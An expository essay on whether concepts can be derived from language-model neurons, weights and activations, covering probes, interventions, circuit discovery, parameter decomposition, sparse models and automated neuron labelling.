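# Deriving concepts and meaning from the neurons, weights and activations of language models

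## What it would mean to derive meaning from neurons

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. What it computes depends on its weights, which are billions and sometimes trillions of numbers. The weights start out random, and an algorithm, not an engineer, sets them during training. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, the algorithm adjusts them slightly after each attempted prediction to make the right word more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design how a model learns and then have to find out what it learned.

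Anyone who has a language model's weights can read all of them and record every intermediate number the model computes on the way to its output. This gives a *neural-level description*, an account of the model's weights, neurons and activations that doesn't mention what any of them stand for. Researchers also describe internal states by what they stand for, as when they say that a model has registered a plural subject, has planned a rhyme, or believes someone is testing it. A state described this way is a *language-level representation*. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks, is largely an attempt to get from neural-level descriptions to language-level representations.

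In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that one could in principle write a whole model as a single giant mathematical function, but that this formula alone would be useless for explaining why the network behaved as it did in a particular context.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "The dogs near the tree", a model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are five. A table of weights then gives each token a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. This vector starts the *residual stream*, the running vector at each text position that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. A large model has dozens of layers, each with two kinds of components.

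Attention moves information between positions. At "tree", an attention head multiplies the residual stream by some of its weights to get a "query" vector. It computes a "key" vector in the same way at "tree" and every earlier position. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Positions with larger dot products get larger shares of attention, and the shares sum to one. The head also computes a third vector at each position, averages these vectors according to the shares, and adds the result to the stream at "tree". If "dogs" has a share of 0.9, most of the added information comes from "dogs". This helps the model predict the coming verb, which has to agree with the plural "dogs" and not with the nearer, singular noun.

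Neurons work within a single position. Each neuron multiplies every number in the stream by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function, which in the simplest version turns negative totals into zero. The result scales a second list of weights, and the layer adds the scaled list to the stream. From here on, *activation* means the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position.

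After the last layer comes the unembedding. Every token in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final vector at "tree". In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of a token $y$, the probability of $y$ is

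$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right).$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "are", "is" and "sleepy", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Exponentiating the scores gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

### Three senses of "derive"

Every step above is arithmetic on fixed numbers, so the weights and the text together determine the scores. (Most chat programs then draw the next word at random according to the probabilities, but that happens after the network has finished.) This illustrates the first sense in which one might derive the high level from the low, *determination*, which means that the low level fixes the high level. Determination is nearly trivial for what the network computes, and hardly anyone disputes it there, but it is less obvious for content. Whether some state at "tree" stands for plurality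 may depend partly on the world outside the network, for instance on the texts that shaped the weights and on the dogs those texts were about.

*Discovery* requires more, because someone with all the weights and activations but no list of concepts would have to find out that the network tracks grammatical number. *Verification* means checking an existing proposal, such as that the network marks the subject's number at "dogs" and that attention copies it to "tree".

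An answer can be determined by the available information and easy to check, yet impractical to find. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, and checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but finding the pair from the product can take longer than anyone is able to wait. Interpreting a network is harder in one respect, because researchers have to choose the test for a correct interpretation as well as run it, whereas the test for a correct factorisation is not in dispute.

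### Concepts as directions

Both discovery and verification need some guess about the form a concept takes inside an activation. The most common guess is the *linear representation hypothesis*, on which a concept is a *direction*, meaning a fixed vector in the space of possible activations, and the concepts present at a given moment add up to the activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

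$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation and each $c_i$ is the vector for one concept.

In an invented example with three numbers per activation, let "dog" be (2, 0, 0), "subject of the sentence" (1, 0, −1) and "plural" (0, 1, 1). The activation at "dogs" is the sum of these, (3, 1, 0). If "singular" is the reverse of "plural", (0, −1, −1), the activation at "dog" in "The dog near the tree" is (3, −1, −2). The two activations differ by (0, 2, 2), and the same difference would separate "cats" from "cat".

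Much of the early support for the idea came from constant differences of this kind. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 finding that, in the word vectors of an older type of network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

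It is unclear how much of an activation the hypothesis is supposed to cover. The strong form, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false because some models arrange the days of the week and the months around a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form is that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues complain, I think fairly, that no counterexample can refute this version, because a defender can always reply that the concept wasn't among the "some".

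 They would have each claim name one model, one layer, one concept and one set of texts, so that it can fail.

Directions in the formula can overlap, so a layer can store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The formula is also a plain sum, so it doesn't record the order of the items it adds. As Zhang and McCoy note, a bag of the numbers 2, 1 and 7 is the same as a bag of 2, 7 and 1.

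### Reading a state and changing it

The standard tool for looking for a concept is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from activations. To look for grammatical number, they collect sentences, label each subject singular or plural, record the activations $h$, and fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^{\top}h + b$ is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. Then they test the probe on sentences that weren't used to train it. In the invented example, $w$ = (0, 1, 0) and $b$ = 0 give 1 for "dogs" and −1 for "dog".

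The researchers choose the concept, the labels and the linear form of the classifier. The classifier then tests only whether the network's activations can be separated that way, and at which layer. The choice of labels can greatly affect the result, as in a case that Lee and colleagues recount of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations contained the board information in both cases, but the first set of labels didn't match how it was represented.

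Probes can also succeed for bad reasons, such as memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to assign each word type a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and measure how much better the original probe does.

Even a successful probe doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond still wouldn't represent the word in any meaningful sense. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers use *interventions*, in which they change an internal state and observe how the output changes. They can delete a direction from an activation, add one, or record an activation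 while the model processes one text and paste it in while the model processes another. If pasting an activation from "The dog near the tree" into "The dogs near the tree" moves probability from "are" to "is", then something in the pasted numbers affects the choice of verb.

Adding a probe's vector to an activation can fail to produce the intended concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe and a displacement are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The invented example supports this. Adding (0, 2, 2), the difference between plural and singular, turns the "dog" activation (3, −1, −2) into (3, 1, 0), the activation for "dogs". Adding twice the probe vector gives (3, 1, −2) instead. The probe also classifies this as plural, but as a sum of concepts it is one "plural",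 three "subjects" and no "dog".

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) directly compared what can be decoded from a model with what the model uses. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream. On harder versions of the task, the probes' readings correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but deleting the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4.

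The same team then trained a model on template sentences like the one about the dogs, with a subject, up to three distracting phrases and a verb. The model chose the right verb form over 99% of the time, and cutting the one attention link from verb to subject reduced its accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

"Decodable but unused" doesn't fully describe the bracket result, though, because when Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. The models were also tiny, and their tasks were ones where a single earlier token determines the answer. Still, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside bracket tasks. It ranks the components of a model's activations separately by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's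 true-or-false answers, and concludes that many of the components a probe relies on are readouts that do not drive behaviour.

Interventions can also miss what a part of a model does. Quanta Magazine reports that after researchers switch off one part, other parts sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function. A deletion that leaves the model's output unchanged is therefore weaker evidence about the part's function than one that impairs it.

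### Levels of description

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry these out. For a bird in flight, these are the aerodynamics, the pattern of flapping, and the muscles and feathers.

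For a language model, the computational level is the easy one because people wrote the training objective, which is to predict the next token. That alone explains some odd behaviour, and lets researchers predict it without looking inside the network. When researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text.

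On this scheme, neurons and weights belong to the implementation level and a claim such as "the model tracks the subject's number" belongs to the algorithmic level, so deriving the claim from the neurons means moving up one level. The boundary between the two levels is hard to locate, however. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur it, and *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), which argues that language models are compatible with formal grammar, places the network itself at the algorithmic level and the grammar at the computational one. Its example is a network that researchers optimised to realise a theory of syllable structure. The theory rules out certain languages entirely, but the network could still learn them given far more training data. Even though researchers deliberately built the theory into the network, the theory's sharp distinctions became differences of degree. Anyone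 verifying a high-level account therefore has to decide how much deviation from it to allow.

Linguists have a more pessimistic version of the worry. In 2005 David Poeppel and David Embick described two obstacles to connecting linguistics with neuroscience. One is a mismatch of grain, since linguists work with fine distinctions and explicit operations while neuroscientists studying language work with much broader categories. The other is a mismatch in kind, which a letter in Inference Review describes as the impossibility of reducing the basic units of linguistic theory to the units that neuroscience currently identifies. Linguistics has units such as syllables and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), neuroscience has units such as neurons and synapses, and neither set of units shows how it corresponds to the other.

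Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, treat the first obstacle as practical and the second as one of principle. They also separate a "maps" problem, finding where in the brain something happens, from a harder "mapping" problem, explicitly aligning the units of the two fields. Language models remove most of the practical obstacle, since researchers can measure them at any level of detail, but the mapping problem remains. Researchers who use a probe to find grammatical number at layer 12 have located the information, but they have yet to show which of the model's numerical operations correspond to agreement between subject and verb.

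The mismatch needn't count against linguistics. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a linguistic theory can be a valid account of linguistic behaviour even if no dedicated circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to it. The mismatch also needn't be permanent. Poeppel and Adolfi point out that physics and chemistry came together in the early twentieth century, but only after physicists had changed their own basic concepts.

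Poeppel and Adolfi's sharpest argument is that what looks like bottom-up discovery nearly always relies on knowledge from the level above. The barn owl locates sounds in the dark, and its brain contains neurons that receive signals through fibres of systematically varying length, and so with systematically varying delays. A scientist who starts from the owl's ability can sensibly look for the mechanism behind it. But Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone starting from the fibres would have described them in terms of varying lengths and delays without already having sound localisation, or something like it, in mind.

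This point applies less to language models than to owls. A researcher can search billions of a model's activations without a candidate concept in mind, which no one can do with a living brain. But the search still returns a list of numbers, and a person who labels it "plural" is using a word taken from existing grammar.

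## Starting from complete knowledge of the parts: a microprocessor and language-model weights

Researchers can observe every part of a microprocessor, as they can with a language model. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed the MOS 6502 chip from the Apple I and the Commodore 64 the way neuroscientists analyse a brain. Engineers already understood the chip, and textbooks contain the correct high-level description, so Jonas and Kording could check how close they had come to it using complete low-level data.

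### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

A team of reverse engineers produced the data by dissolving the chip's casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographing the silicon through a microscope, and working out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram runs real games and gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The wiring and the game's code together determine everything on the screen.

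They hoped to recover the description that computer science undergraduates learn. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the contents of two registers (small internal stores) to an arithmetic unit that adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

To imitate studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 stopped exactly one game. These transistors do generic jobs, such as forming part of an adder, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong, and the result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. Brown's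 *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had earlier imagined a similar study, in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with display problems share damage to the video card. She learns which parts are necessary for which functions, but still can't explain how a computer works.

Jonas and Kording next treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted how often the transistor "fired" against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors fired much more often at particular brightness levels, much as neurons in the visual system respond most to particular stimuli. But the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness, and their firing patterns probably reflect different stages of the game. A probe can mislead in the same way when it reads out information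 that the rest of a network doesn't use.

Another analysis used all the transistors at once. If $X$ is a table of every transistor's activity at every moment, non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two much smaller tables without negative entries such that

$$X \approx WH.$$

Here $W$ records how much each transistor takes part in each of a few patterns, and $H$ records how strong each pattern is at each moment. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

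These matches are real, and none of the other analyses came as close to discovery. But the factorisation produced only unlabelled patterns, and the labels came from the list of 25 signals. Someone who learned from it that the chip has a clock would also still be far from knowing that it fetches and executes instructions.

An analysis of which regions of the chip influence which others was partly correct. It detected that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic), but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

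### Does the failure carry over to neural networks?

Researchers have far better access to a neural network than to a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that experiments on a network are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene anywhere with arbitrary precision. But the simulated chip offered the same access, so lack of access can't have been the problem there.

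Control over the input is a better candidate. Jonas and Kording deliberately studied whole games, which use many of the chip's functions at once, and only while the games were starting up. They thought lesions would have been far more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was executing. A researcher can easily control a language model's input, for example by comparing two sentences that differ only in "dog" and "dogs". The chip study is therefore strong evidence against trying to discover a system's design by running standard analyses on complex behaviour, but weaker evidence against targeted experiments.

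Jonas and Kording themselves blame the methods. They used linear techniques on a nonlinear device and did not search for a hierarchy of parts within parts. They also say that better theories would have helped, since anyone who knew that microprocessors have adders could have looked for them. Looking for adders would be verification, which requires having the high-level concept in advance, as Poeppel and Adolfi argued about the barn owl.

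Neural networks may be even harder to analyze than the microprocessor. A small team designed the 6502 from named modules with clear functions, but a trained network may not divide so neatly. A method that succeeded on the chip could therefore still fail on a language model. Jonas and Kording's proposal to screen methods by testing them on systems with known answers seems right.

### Transformers with an answer key

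Interpretability researchers can build such systems by choosing a program first and then making a transformer that runs it. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights without training. Take a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". In the compiled model, a layer of neurons marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then attends equally to all positions so far, which averages the marks. For the input "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The compiler also records which numbers in the residual stream hold each variable, so researchers who test a method on the model can check its results against that record.

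A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. Most circuit-finding methods try removing connections between components and keep those whose removal changes the output. On small Tracr models, ACDC, a well-known method, finds nearly all the right connections. This is a fairly easy test because compiled weights are mostly zeros and the variables don't overlap. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test models, is harder. Its transformers are trained in the ordinary way, but with an added penalty that forces chosen components to carry chosen variables and stops the other components from affecting the output. The resulting weights look more like those of a normal model. Methods still recover much of the circuit, but imperfectly, and some do better than others.

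Even a method that scores perfectly on these tests doesn't recover the program. It returns a list of connections, which doesn't show that the model computes a fraction. The researchers also have to supply the inputs and choose which output to measure.

### Splitting trained weights into parts

A normally trained model comes without an answer key, and it isn't obvious what its parts are. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a single computation can be spread over several attention heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, let an optimiser choose the parts. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of very simple matrices:

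$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each term in the sum, which they call a subcomponent, takes the dot product of the incoming activation with its read vector $v_c$ and outputs its write vector $u_c$ multiplied by the result. Suppose the read vector is the earlier probe for grammatical number, which gives a positive value at "dogs" and a negative one at "dog". If the write vector raised the score of "are" and lowered that of "is", the subcomponent would favour the right verb in both cases.

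Endlessly many sums of this kind add up to the same matrix, so the training objective has to pick out a good one. It does so as follows:

1. The subcomponents have to add up to the original weights. An extra term holds whatever is left over, and a penalty keeps that term small.
2. A second network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every position in the text. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent there would change the model's output, and 0 means that it wouldn't.
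3. The optimiser multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights. Important subcomponents therefore stay intact, while unimportant ones can shrink by any amount. If the model's predictions change, the objective imposes a penalty.
4. The optimiser picks some of these multipliers at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
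5. Two further penalties favour having few important subcomponents at each position, and having subcomponents that are important only rarely. This discourages one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs.

The adversarial search is the main addition to an earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which relied on random multipliers. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would class both as unimportant. The adversarial search can remove one and keep the other, which shows that both matter. Without this search, an optimiser could also create a separate part for every training text. The resulting lookup table would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but have nothing to do with how the model works.

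Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 on average mattered at any one position. Raising the limit on subcomponents up to eightfold hardly changed the number used, which is some evidence that the method was finding structure in the model and not just filling the available space.

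The decomposition is still only a rough approximation of the original model. With only the important subcomponents running, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. The protection against adversaries is also limited. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the model's text was still partly sensible, but after 160 steps its predictions were almost unrelated to the original model's.

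This is discovery in the sense that nobody gave the optimiser a list of concepts, though the researchers did supply the form of the parts and the measure of simplicity. Afterwards, a language model labelled each subcomponent by describing what was common to the texts on which that subcomponent mattered. Some of these labels missed things that the researchers later noticed.

### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce "her" on its own, without testing the set adversarially. Six subcomponents were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. These six form two interpretable pathways. One picks up something like femaleness at "princess", and attention in the last layer carries it to "lost". The other detects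 the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. Some further checks support this account. Removing the subcomponent that carries the femaleness information to "lost" changes the full model's top prediction to "his", and the same six subcomponents also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

The six subcomponents are sufficient to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. When an adversary partly restored some of the other, supposedly irrelevant subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The researchers then repeated the search with adversarial testing and got 150 subcomponents, but an adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. They don't claim to understand all 150.

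The same team also tried to use their understanding to edit the model. They found a subcomponent that matters almost only at the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and replaced its write vector with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit needed no training examples, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects, and the team says they picked an easy case. Editing the weights with a predictable result is a harder test of a label than finding a plausible set of example texts.

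### Training a model to be readable

If the weights of ordinary models are too tangled to read, researchers can instead train models with far fewer nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers this way to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

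They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They removed a component by freezing its value at its average over the training data. For the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Keeping only such a circuit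 preserves performance on its task, and deleting only the circuit badly damages performance.

The best evidence that these accounts are right comes from a different task, deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far, much like the compiled program that computes a fraction. It then treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If so, the model should make mistakes on very long nested lists, because the extra items dilute the average, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, although nobody had used them to work out the circuit.

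Researchers supplied a lot here as well. They wrote the tasks and the permitted answers, chose three circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the quotation circuit without knowing the task, since its main components have only 41 connections. They think this would be hard for the bracket circuit, which has 283 connections even without some components they left out of the simplified account.

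A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

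As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learned to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" value and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. This is promising, but two small edits don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one.

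### Reading labels off the weights

Most labels for internal components come from activations. Researchers run a lot of text through a model, collect the passages that activate a component most, and ask another language model what the passages have in common. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that derives labels from weights instead. It needs a transcoder, a wide network that imitates one of the model's layers of neurons with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

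The contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is then

$$a_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $a_i$ is how active the earlier feature is, $d_i$ is its decoder vector and $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder vector. Only $a_i$ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed, so it can serve as a permanent connection strength between the two features.

WeightLens goes through the layers in order. For each feature, it computes the dot product of the encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with values far above the rest. It adds the tokens already assigned to strongly connected earlier features. Then it runs the model on each candidate token, discards those that don't activate the feature, and uses the remaining tokens as the feature's label.

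The surviving labels for Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, were generally clearer than labels derived from activations, meaning that a reader could better use them to write new text that activates the feature. But WeightLens found labels for only 33% of the features in Gemma 2, 25% in a small Llama model and 59% in GPT-2 Small. It can't describe features that depend on context. For example, one feature in Gemma's twelfth layer responds to things the text has already mentioned, often after words such as "the" or "this", and no list of tokens would describe that pattern.

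The method's name is also slightly misleading, because researchers have to train the transcoder on activations before there are any features to label. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested whether amplifying a feature pushes the output towards the concept in its label, scores were close to zero for every kind of label, including those from activations. They suspect that similar concepts are spread over many features and layers, so changing one feature has little effect.

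### How hard is it to find a circuit?

All these methods are heuristics, which often find something useful but don't guarantee the best answer. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether any efficient method could give such a guarantee. Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, without attention.

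Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide, for a given network, input and number $k$, whether some set of at most $k$ neurons gives the same output as the full network on that input when all the other neurons are switched off. Checking a proposed set takes a single run of the network, but there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 neurons out of 1,000. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

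If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is intractable. Many of the problems stay hard when the network or the circuit is restricted in size or shape, and efficient methods can't guarantee even an approximately right answer. Adolfi and van Rooij had already argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023) that this difficulty would remain if scientists removed all the practical obstacles to studying a system.

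Some less ambitious searches are easy. One is to find a set of neurons that is sufficient for the right output and includes at least one neuron whose loss would break it. If a researcher switches off a network's neurons one by one until none are left, the output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so at some point switching off one particular neuron breaks it. The neurons still on just before that point form such a set. By repeatedly halving the range of possible points, the researcher can find one among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs, but the set may include hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing. It is also easy to find neurons that respond to one given list of inputs and not to another.

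These results rule out an efficient procedure that finds the smallest circuit in every network, but the networks people actually train could still be much easier than the worst case, just as 1,000,000 is easy to factorise although factorising is hard in general. Researchers can also change the network to make the search easier, as Gao and colleagues did. Their search sometimes left in unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand, so their circuits are small but not proven to be the smallest. Such circuits are often good enough for understanding a model, though someone still has to work out what their neurons represent.

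### Could the explanation be short enough?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could have built something far smaller. A summary, they add, will also leave out rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases that matter for safety. To illustrate the difficulty, they cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers spent months identifying components for a single task, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

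The argument is convincing against a complete summary of a large model, but few researchers are trying to write one. It also fails to distinguish a model's mechanisms from its contents. A paragraph can't replace an encyclopedia, but it can explain how the encyclopedia is organised and how to look something up in it. Many of a language model's parameters may likewise store facts. If so, a short account of how the model retrieves them would be possible and useful. The worry about rare cases is harder to answer.

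Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the same idea of compression but draw a more hopeful conclusion. For them, understanding something means having a shorter description of it that also lets a person predict it. They argue that a network that performs well on new text must have learned regularities in its training data, not merely memorised it. Its internal structure must reflect those regularities, so an explanation of that structure can be right or wrong.

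Whether people could understand it is a further question. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, humans could learn some of the concepts that a machine uses and humans don't yet understand, given good explanations and enough time. Others might be "alien concepts" that no explanation could convey. *Explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, only that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is.

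The point about compression establishes that shorter descriptions of the data exist, but that isn't a reason for optimism either. A terabyte of weights may be an excellent compression of its training text and still be far too long for anyone to read.

The two sides are also closer than they first appear on how precise an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model can tolerate gaps that would be unacceptable to someone who has to guarantee its safety. It therefore matters a lot how much a readable account leaves out. For "The princess lost her crown", the readable account had six parts, and the one that held up better under adversarial testing had 150.

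## Single neurons and sparse features as units of meaning

A transformer is already divided into neurons, so the most direct way to derive concepts from it would be to label each neuron with what it responds to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That is too many neurons to label by hand, so they used GPT-4 to write and check the labels.

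### Explain, simulate, score

Course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, which treats each neuron separately:

1. Explain. GPT-4 receives the excerpts that activate the neuron most, with the neuron's value at every token, and writes a short description such as "color-related words".
2. Simulate. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other text, and predicts the neuron's value at each token.
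3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true values, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, reached 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models. The researchers also tried directions that weren't single neurons. They started from random directions in the tenth layer, then repeatedly asked GPT-4 for a label and adjusted the direction to fit it. This raised the average score to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The result shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but not that the model uses them, since the optimiser was selecting for describability.

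Even the best labels were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences containing things that each label covers, and searched a large corpus for text that activates its neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

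Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "years 2000 and 2001". The label is scored on five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, all of which contain "2000", and five random excerpts, which will almost never contain "2001". The false half of the label is therefore rarely tested, and the score is close to perfect.

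Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels imply. If a neuron represents years, for example, copying its value from one prompt into another should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found little to no causal effect across their tests.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

One reason for the low scores is that no single label fits many neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which can be shown in a network with only two numbers per activation.

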